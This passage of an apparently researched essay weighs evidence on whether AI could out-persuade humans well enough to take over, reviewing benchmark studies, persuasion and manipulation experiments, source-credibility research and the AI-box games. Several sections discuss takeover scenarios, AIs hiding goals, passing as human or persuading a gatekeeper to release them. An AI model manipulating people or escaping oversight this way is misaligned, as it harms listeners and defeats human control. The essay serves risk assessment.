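Other explanations are possible. Stars earn their rank partly through luck, so some would have slipped the next year wherever they worked. The comparison with analysts who stayed helps to rule this out. It is harder to rule out that small banks tended to hire stars already in decline while big banks hired those on the way up, which would produce much the same pattern. Moving itself may also have hurt the analysts' performance. Groysberg and colleagues describe resentful coworkers who withheld information from newcomers, and stars who were slow to drop old habits. That could explain the two-year dip after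 a sideways move, but it doesn't explain so well why those who moved down did worse for longer.

The measure of performance is also open to question. Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, found that the rankings from 1993 to 2005 depended mostly on recognition, although performance sometimes mattered too. Their sample was 5,941 analysts, according to a summary by Li's university, HKUST (2013). If investors vote for names they know, a star who leaves a famous bank may lose votes while making forecasts that are just as good. Groysberg and colleagues point to earlier studies in which ranked analysts did forecast more accurately, so the rankings probably aren't only about fame. But some of the 20% may still reflect a loss of audience rather than of ability to analyse companies.

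### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Heart surgeons allow a cleaner comparison because many of them operate at more than one hospital during the same period, so a researcher can compare the same surgeon's results across hospitals without waiting for a change of job. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied 38,577 bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. They tested whether recent practice made a surgeon's patients less likely to die, and whether it mattered where the surgeon had practiced.

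Patients were more likely to survive if their surgeon had recently operated more often at the same hospital. More operations at other hospitals did not significantly improve survival. Some of what a surgeon gains from practice therefore seems to be familiarity with a particular hospital, including its staff and equipment.

The finding concerns the benefit of recent practice, which is only one part of surgical skill. A surgeon in an unfamiliar operating theatre still knows how to perform a bypass, while someone without surgical training wouldn't, even with the same recent practice at the hospital. The finding may also have other explanations. A hospital may send more patients to surgeons who are already doing well there, or it may give its regular surgeons easier cases, with differences that don't appear in the records.

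Both studies suggest that people lose something when they leave familiar surroundings, but an AI might lose less. It could bring its software and many copies of itself, like an analyst who brings a whole team. It would still have to learn how the new organisation works, and it couldn't bring the reputation of the old one.

### Why the agent's share isn't a constant

Groysberg and colleagues also cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers between 1992 and 1998, which attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. The study compared professional managers with one another, after their employers had already turned away people who couldn't do the job, so the 30% doesn't measure how much individuals contribute to success in finance generally. If the funds had hired managers at random from the general population, the individual's share would have been larger.

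The social relations model has this limit. Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that the model treats the actors and partners as samples from a population and estimates how much their effects vary across that population. With a different population, the shares can change greatly. In the table where the effects add, agents accounted for 45% of the variation. If C is replaced with an agent D that shifts the three audiences by 44, 40 and 36 pp, the agents' share rises to 96%, although A, B and the audiences behave exactly as before.

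Even if human persuaders differ little from one another, as some arguments for a limit on AI persuasion claim, that only describes variation among humans and doesn't show that AI can't become much more persuasive. The runners in an Olympic final differ in speed by a few per cent, but a motorcycle is much faster than all of them. This comparison gives no reason to think that AI could exceed human persuaders in the same way. Settling the question would require testing agents outside the human range or showing that there is a low limit on how far anyone can persuade the audiences.

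A zero share can also be misleading, because a capability that every agent has equally raises the average without adding to the differences between agents. In the table where the results depend on the pairings, the actor effects are all zero, yet each agent shifts opinion by 7 percentage points on average. Variance shares are useful for choosing between agents, but a forecaster also needs to know what all of them can do.

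### A single scale for AI ability

AI researchers face a similar question when they give many models the same set of tests. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single score per model can summarise most of the results. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people in 1904 and proposed a general factor of intelligence, *g*. Researchers use factor analysis to find the score that best accounts for the correlations and to calculate how much of the variation it explains. They first put all the tests on a common scale, which removes differences in difficulty between them, so the percentages aren't comparable with the 45% above.

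The general factor in AI is strong. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with a typical 40 to 50% in humans, though they thought the similarity of their tests might have inflated the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. For creative tasks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% across 83 models.

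Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how well a single number can summarize a model's performance across benchmarks. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and included 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the leading factor accounted for 74.5% of their shared variance. Zhu then took the four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, hid each in turn, and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain depended on the prediction method, since methods based on decision trees did better with the single average, though they fitted the data less well overall.

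A single number works well for choosing between current models on tasks like these, but it is less clear what that number measures. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on different tasks rise together. A psychologist who gave one set of tests to children aged five to fifteen would also find a strong general factor, much of it due to age. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out no real change.

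*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a statistical *g*, which only summarises correlations, from a causal one, a single capacity that produces them. Unlike human subjects, who come from a natural population, AI models are deliberate attempts to improve on earlier ones. Developers also train them on much the same text and aim at well-known benchmarks, so scores could rise together even if models had no single underlying ability. Krakauer also found that the leading factor's share on four benchmarks was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, after models that reason at length had arrived. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is at most a hint of specialisation.

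The distinction between the two kinds of *g* affects the first premise of the argument for unlimited growth, that social skill follows from general intelligence. If a single capacity produces the correlations, an advance in mathematics is some evidence of an advance in persuasion. But the correlations could also exist because developers work on everything they measure, in which case a skill that nobody measures or trains may lag behind. The benchmark data don't show which explanation is right. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the strong factor partly to a fault in the tests, many of which measure the same thing.

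### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against the scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single scale altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Producing a single score requires sorting a great many kinds of goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. There is no uniquely correct way to do either, so two equally plausible scoring schemes could give the same system very different scores.

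Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which surpasses people at some tasks and makes errors at others that few people would make. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but they deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. Solving such puzzles may correlate with wider abilities in humans, but that correlation need not hold in AI. The same reasoning counts against sceptics who dismiss a model because of one ridiculous mistake. Humans fall for optical illusions, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

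Zhu's benchmark results don't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because they compare AI models only with one another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated, and the average correlation on these benchmarks was 0.79. That supports ranking one model above another, but it doesn't show where a human would fall on the same scale. A person may be far worse than a model at recalling scientific facts and far better at judging which colleague is about to resign, and no correlation among models can determine how to add those two differences together. Takeover forecasts usually need the comparison with humans, so the general factor supports them less than its size suggests.

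One good reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that the choice of weights matters only when each side is better at something. If an AI were better than people at every task, every reasonable weighting would put it ahead. Bostrom comes close to this when he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a complete lead is unlikely, because people will probably keep some strengths for as long as their minds and AI systems are built differently. They may be right, but to take over, an AI would only need to be good enough at the tasks the takeover required.

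A forecaster therefore has to compare AI with humans one task at a time. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures whether a model can change a person's mind. The closest is probably τ²-Bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer. When Zhu grouped the tests by similarity, τ²-Bench was the economic benchmark that stood apart. One benchmark is weak evidence that dealing with others is a separate skill, but a high general score is also weak evidence that a model can persuade people.

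## Persuasion: how results vary with the audience, the subject and the cost to the listener

Experiments on persuasion test directly whether an AI can change people's minds, and several compare AI with skilled humans. In most, listeners only give an opinion, though in a few they are asked to risk a quiz prize or give away a small bonus. Forecasts of AI takeover usually assume that people will give up much more, so it matters whether AI is still as persuasive when listeners have more to lose by agreeing.

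### When agreeing costs nothing

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three experiments covered ten proposals about UK policy. Listeners rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for one side, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to this group.

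The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and canvassers from a British firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers got the list of issues a week in advance, and the debaters practised on real listeners first. Persuaders could win cash bonuses of £1,000.

AI shifted opinion by 13.9 percentage points (pp), the elite debaters by 8.3 pp and the canvassers by 6.9 pp. Individuals within each human group differed little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 pp. The best individual, a debater with extra coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp. Each person's estimate is adjusted towards the group average because nobody held enough conversations for a precise measurement. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 human results in the first two experiments were significantly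 above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

AI was well above the narrow range of persuasiveness found among humans, so that range did not indicate a limit on persuasion, at least for opinions in a text chat.

AI also kept its lead across subjects and audiences. It beat the human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues divided listeners into 49 overlapping subgroups by demographics, politics and psychology, and AI had a significant lead of 3.3 to 9.0 points in 45 of them.

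Listeners' initial views made more difference. AI led by 8.7 pp among listeners a quarter of the way up the range of initial support and by 3.7 pp among those three quarters of the way up, partly because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. But of the listeners who began opposed to the side their partner argued for, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Knowledge of the issue slightly reduced AI's lead, from 7.0 to 5.4 pp.

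In terms of the social relations model, AI has a large actor effect. An actor effect alone would give AI the same lead on every issue, but its lead varied about threefold. Some of that variation is chance, but the rest depends on the subject. A single score for each persuader would have predicted the winner correctly on every issue but predicted the margin poorly.

The ranking is also recent. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was about as persuasive as humans on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

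All the listeners in the newer experiments were paid volunteers from one online platform, and their partners were strangers. People who would never sign up to discuss policy with a stranger may respond differently. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that much persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, where the listener trusts the persuader. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might not be more persuasive than someone the listener trusts.

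### Speed and the number of claims

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AIs to roughly the debaters' pace and message length, which reduced those AIs' effect by 4.2 percentage points.

Debaters in the same experiment also had a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. After coaching, they trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 pp, which put them level with the slowed one. Uncoached debaters had trailed by 6.0 pp in the first experiment, so the slowed AI might still beat uncoached debaters slightly, but the two never competed in the same experiment.

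Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of this. An unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and a slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they shifted opinion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no remaining difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

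This evidence is partly correlational, because slowing an AI changes more than its supply of facts. Listeners felt less understood by the slowed AI and enjoyed talking to it less, though their opinion of its arguments fell further. It is also unclear why more claims should work better. Each claim may persuade a little, a long list may be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Accuracy seems to have mattered little, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and listeners mostly failed to notice the inaccuracies.

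Slowing the AI is close to a duplicate test. The same models, with the same knowledge, lost their lead over the best humans when the channel became narrower. The ability to write 294 relevant words in a second is intrinsic, but to persuade anyone with it, the AI needs a channel that carries long messages and a listener who will read them. A chat window with a paid participant provides both. In a spoken conversation, an AI can't usefully talk much faster than a person, though voices and faces might help either side in other ways.

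The chat window also slowed the humans down, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of their messages, but a real campaigner with a file of ready answers would be quicker.

The slowed AI's tie is only limited support for scepticism, because the AI kept about 10 of its 14 points and was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A company could also run thousands of slow conversations at once, which no debater can do.

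### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points (pp) to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 pp larger than the human persuaders'.

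The ranking lasted, but most of the effect faded. In a forecast, how much the fading matters depends on how long the AI needs people to stay persuaded. It matters a great deal if the AI needs millions of people to keep supporting it, because one conversation with each would not be enough, but not if it only needs a committee to vote its way that afternoon. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future work.

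### When a wrong answer costs money

One earlier experiment did test repeated persuasion, over the course of a quiz (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). Participants answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers, which gave them a reason to resist. A persuader, either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for one answer, which was wrong on about half the questions. The human persuaders earned money whenever participants chose the answer they had argued for.

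Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer humans argued for 59.9% of the time. Both figures include people who would have picked that answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the effect. Participants working alone got 70.2% of answers right. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, so Claude lowered it about twice as much as people who were paid to mislead. When the persuader argued for right answers, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude.

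The ranking was less stable here than in the policy experiments. A second model, DeepSeek v3, significantly outperformed humans only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% to 28.2%), not when it argued for correct ones or overall. This may be partly because around 90% of participants accepted a correct answer from either kind of persuader, which left little room for a lead. The comparison is also weaker than the one for Claude, because the humans came from the earlier experiment. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are more useful for understanding what affects an AI's lead than for estimating its size today.

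Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about one point per question, while the humans stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed Claude only 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Rejecting a human's false argument made no such difference. Liu and colleagues hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and a ten-question quiz is short, but the results suggest a problem for any AI that has to mislead the same people repeatedly. The problem would be smaller for an AI that mostly tells the truth, because participants' willingness to accept correct answers did not significantly decline.

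Liu and colleagues attribute some of Claude's success to words of total conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely". But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked this with newer models, the AI used fewer such words than humans did and was still more persuasive. A confident tone may help more in a trivia quiz, where listeners have little else to judge by, than in an argument about policy.

### Choosing a product

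A shopper who takes bad advice ends up with a worse product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose one book to keep from a Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

Among readers who used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4% chose one, which is about what chance would produce. A chat assistant that simply showed the sponsored books first did little better, at 26.8%. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade readers to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. The share was 55.5%, not significantly lower, when the researchers also warned readers that the assistant would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored".

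In this experiment, the assistant's words had a large effect on readers' choices, and a prominent place in the list had very little. The study found no significant differences between five models from different companies, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one product. The assistants were most successful when they belittled the alternatives, by raising doubts about them or describing them briefly and flatly. That works best for an adviser with no competition, and here the assistant described every book the reader was comparing, with no rival bookseller to dispute the descriptions.

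Readers could then keep their book or swap it for $1. About a third kept it, and the share was nearly the same among those the assistant had persuaded as among everyone else. After the researchers explained what had happened, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive assistant, but most readers who had wanted to keep their book still did.

The stakes were small, though. In a pilot, almost everyone gave up the book when the researchers offered $2 instead, and people may not argue hard with an assistant over something they value at less than that. The experiment also had no human salespeople, so it can't show whether AI sells books better than a good bookseller.

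### Giving up part of a bonus

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both opinions and spending. They used Google DeepMind's method for testing manipulation on its Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. They either read cards that favoured one side or talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive anyone.

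Participants could then use some of their bonus money. In the policy study, they could donate it to a campaign group; in the investment study, stake it on their chosen strategy; and in the health study, exchange it for a trial of their supplement. The table compares the cards with the version of the model instructed to manipulate. The percentages for changing sides cover only people who started on the other side.

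| Subject | Changed sides (cards) | Changed sides (AI) | Committed money (cards) | Committed money (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Investment | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who changed sides divided by the number who didn't. For investment, the odds were 3.4 times as high with the AI as with the cards, compared with 2.1 times for policy and 1.4 times for health. The researchers conclude that results in one domain don't predict results in another.

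The AI looks weakest on health partly because the cards did so well there. They were presented as reviews from other users, which participants seem to have found convincing. In absolute terms, the AI changed more minds about supplements than about policy. But participants also found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training, and the version instructed not to deceive did no better than the cards.

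The AI had less effect on what people did with their money than on their opinions. Only the effect on investment was clearly larger than chance would produce, and people who invest expect to get their money back with a profit. When participants had to give money up, the AI added between one and three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Audiences also differed by country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, the UK and the US, which were mostly alike. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit money or agree to take some action, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons are evidence of a partner effect, but they pool the different conditions, so they can't show whether the AI had a bigger advantage over the cards in one country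 than in another.

The study also tested whether a model that manipulates more often succeeds more often. In conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic with instructions to use them, and 8.8% without. The number of people it influenced didn't differ significantly, so a company can't judge how dangerous a model is by counting its attempts at manipulation. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model spoke ill of some group. This doesn't prove that appeals to fear or guilt backfire, because the model may have used them when it was already failing to persuade.

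The last of four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, on charity donations, had a much larger effect on spending. It favored the human persuaders, because the canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023 and were again raising money for that charity. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 7 pence more per listener than an unrelated chat did, and the AI raised 21 pence more.

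The most likely reason the two studies' results differ is that the AI argued for the donation itself in the charity experiment, but for an opinion in the policy study, where the researchers asked for money afterwards. Changing someone's opinion apparently does little to make them donate unless the persuader also asks for money. The recipients also differed, as one was a famous charity and the others were invented campaign groups.

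The effect on giving didn't last. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had made a detectable difference to what they gave.

### A serious loss

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. These experiments partly test that prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that some tasks, including persuasion and forecasting political events, involve so much unavoidable chance that nobody can do them very well, and that humans are already close to the limit.

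Their reasoning looks weak when applied to opinions. AI beat champion debaters by a wide margin in text chats, so the debaters cannot have been close to the limit of what anyone could achieve there.

The prediction itself is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor said they weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. Their stronger defence is that the experiments tested individuals who had to type every word, while the prediction was mainly about teams with tools. They could also reasonably say that the AI won by writing more and faster, and that it only tied with coached debaters when it had to slow down. But that doesn't help much in judging a takeover forecast, because a real AI would have no reason to slow down.

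Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test of whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interest. Participants in that test gave a £20 bonus to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected because people often choose to give to charity. The £1 experiment is open to the same objection. The quiz is a better test, since participants who believed a false argument lost money and got nothing in return. Claude beat the human persuaders in the quiz, but they had no special training, and the participants didn't know they were acting against their interests because they thought they were choosing the right answer.

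In the takeover forecast *AI 2027*, the committee members think they are beating China, not sacrificing themselves to please Agent-5. An AI that can make a harmful choice look like a good one doesn't need to persuade anyone to accept a loss, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could be right without making such a scenario much less likely. Their prediction is a stronger objection to forecasts in which an AI talks a guard into releasing it, or an engineer into betraying an employer, when the person knows what they stand to lose.

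No one in these experiments was asked to risk a job, their savings or a prison sentence. No listener had a colleague who argued the other side, and none of the experiments compared AI with people whose work is persuading others to accept large losses, such as fraudsters and recruiters of spies. The most direct tests would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues used fictitious funds and supplements because, they say, researchers can't defensibly cause real harm to their participants.

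There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible, and that there is no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab. The UK's AI Security Institute, which supported the Hackenburg experiments, describes some attempts at persuasion in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Extremists have used AI for recruitment, and during a test a model tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute adds that such examples don't show how effective this kind of influence might be.

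Tadepalli makes a good argument against forecasts in which AI sways whole populations. The experiments suggest why that would be difficult, since few people will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments unless they are paid, and most of the effect disappears within months. The argument is weaker against forecasts about an AI that already works inside an organisation. Staff there read what it writes every day as part of their job, and it may need them to agree only once.

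Researchers could study higher stakes without harming anyone. They could give listeners a bonus of £1, £20 or £200, have AI and trained humans try to persuade them to give it up for no good cause, and pay everyone in full afterwards. It would support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction if AI's lead over humans shrank to nothing as the sums grew, and it would be strong evidence against it if the lead held steady up to £200.

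## Persuasion: how results vary with who is thought to be speaking

Almost all the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their listeners. In ordinary life, people usually know who is speaking to them, or think they do, and this affects whether they believe what they hear. Psychologists study this as source credibility, which is how much an audience trusts the person or organisation it thinks sent a message. An exact copy of a speaker could use the same words and still fail to persuade an audience that thought it was someone else.

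### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four topics of the day. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source, and the researchers varied whether this was a source most students trusted or one few did. For example, an article about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% had.

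Students gave their opinions five days before reading the articles, immediately afterwards, and four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards an article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. Immediately after reading, this net figure was 23% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students did about equally well on a quiz about the facts in either case (84% and 82%), so they understood the articles from distrusted sources but were less likely to accept them.

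The gap depended on the topic. Oppenheimer had a net effect of 36% and *Pravda* had none, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Only 61 students completed all three questionnaires, so the figures for single topics are rough.

Four weeks later, the gap had disappeared, with a net change of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought students still remembered some of the arguments but no longer connected them with the source, so distrust no longer made the arguments less persuasive. Psychologists call this delayed rise in a distrusted source's influence the sleeper effect, and it has proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 people and found no rise, although the effect of trusted sources did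 fade. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish a true sleeper effect from a relative one, in which the gap closes because the trusted source's effect fades.

An AI that people distrust is therefore at its greatest disadvantage when it needs an immediate decision. The disadvantage may shrink over several weeks, but if that is mostly because a trusted speaker's influence fades, the AI gains little.

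### What a speaker adds to the words

Suppose someone tells you to take a month off work. If a stranger says it, you have little reason to listen. If your doctor says it, the advice is evidence about your health, because the doctor knows things you can't easily check and could lose their licence for giving reckless advice. If your mother says it, you know she wants you to be well and that you will have to face her if you ignore her. If your employer says it, you now have permission to take the month off.

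A doctor is persuasive partly because of knowledge, which a duplicate of the doctor would share, but patients would still need to recognise the duplicate as a doctor. A mother's persuasiveness comes from a long relationship, and an employer's from their position. Speakers can also gain trust by sharing a risk. A climber who says a rope will hold and then hangs from it is more convincing than an AI that says the same but can't fall.

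Who is speaking should matter least when listeners can judge an argument for themselves, more when they have to rely on the speaker's word, and most when the words are effective because of the speaker's position, as with the employer.

### Telling people that the author is an AI

Most experiments on AI labels use arguments that people can judge for themselves. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

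The messages raised support by 9.7 percentage points (pp) on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Readers who thought the author was an AI moved about 1 pp less than those who thought it was a human expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 pp less to 0.8 pp more. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Older readers, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

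Some earlier studies found that AI labels had a larger negative effect. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. But participants in that experiment judged the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people's opinions changed. People can think less of a message and still be just as influenced by it.

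Labeling a chatbot as AI also can't do much if people already know it is one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot, which shifted opinion by 12.6 percentage points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98 to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of online comments, some readers suspected that AI had written comments labeled as human because the writing was too polished, so people evidently make their own guesses about authorship regardless of the label.

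### When people think the AI is human

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an AI's persuasiveness changes when people are allowed to believe it is a person. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it, and the researchers described GPT-4o as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. However, only 45% of those told about an expert clearly referred to a human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

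*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough deception. Its 554 participants disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. Some debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. Others had the same kind of debate but thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable.

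Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when people knew they were debating an AI and by 13 points when they thought the AI was a person. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The roughly 180 who remained may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 had been included and hadn't changed their minds at all, the average for the human label would have been about 9 points, and most of the gap would disappear. If the gap is real, an AI could persuade people more by passing as human, even as a stranger with no medical training.

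### When people learn what the AI wants

Knowing a speaker's motives can affect persuasion more than knowing whether the speaker is a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. This halved the chatbot's effect to 6.3 percentage points, and participants argued back more. The disclosure might work less well once people got used to it.

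DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their political party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about economics. The strongest warning, which came with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the other party, reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34% of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

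But people can trust an AI less and still be just as influenced by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot told to take their side. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but left them about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the chatbot still made people feel understood. A speaker who agrees with you may also be harder to resist, since there is nothing to argue against.

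In a takeover scenario, even a very good disclosure might leave out the most important information, the AI's goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show participants the chatbot's goal because they had written it. If an AI had picked up its own goal in training, that goal wouldn't appear in its instructions, and the company that deployed the AI might not know about it.

### What the label experiments leave open

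Gallegos and colleagues labeled policy messages as the work of either an unknown AI expert or an unknown human expert. They deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and logic. No reader was friends with the supposed author, owed the author obedience, or would have suffered alongside the author if the advice turned out badly. The study therefore did not test the advantages that a mother, a doctor or an employer has, and it does not show that an AI persuades as well as anyone else who says the same thing.

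An experiment on those advantages would need real relationships. For example, researchers could ask people to let a friend send them a recommendation written by an AI, then compare its effect when the AI sends it directly. If the recommendation were much more persuasive coming from the friend, the difference would come from the relationship, since the words would be identical.

The label experiments also mostly measure opinions rather than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conversations that most changed people's attitudes to a cause were not the ones that most often led them to act on it. So a label that doesn't change people's opinions could still affect whether they sign a petition or hand over a password.

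### The AI-box games

Some people think an AI could persuade a person to hand over something much more important without any friendship or authority. They often cite a series of games that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a sealed computer, and the other player, the gatekeeper, decided whether to let it out. They typed messages to each other in private for at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised one gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, $10 and another, David McFadzean, $20 if they kept the AI in, but both let it out. He later reported playing three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

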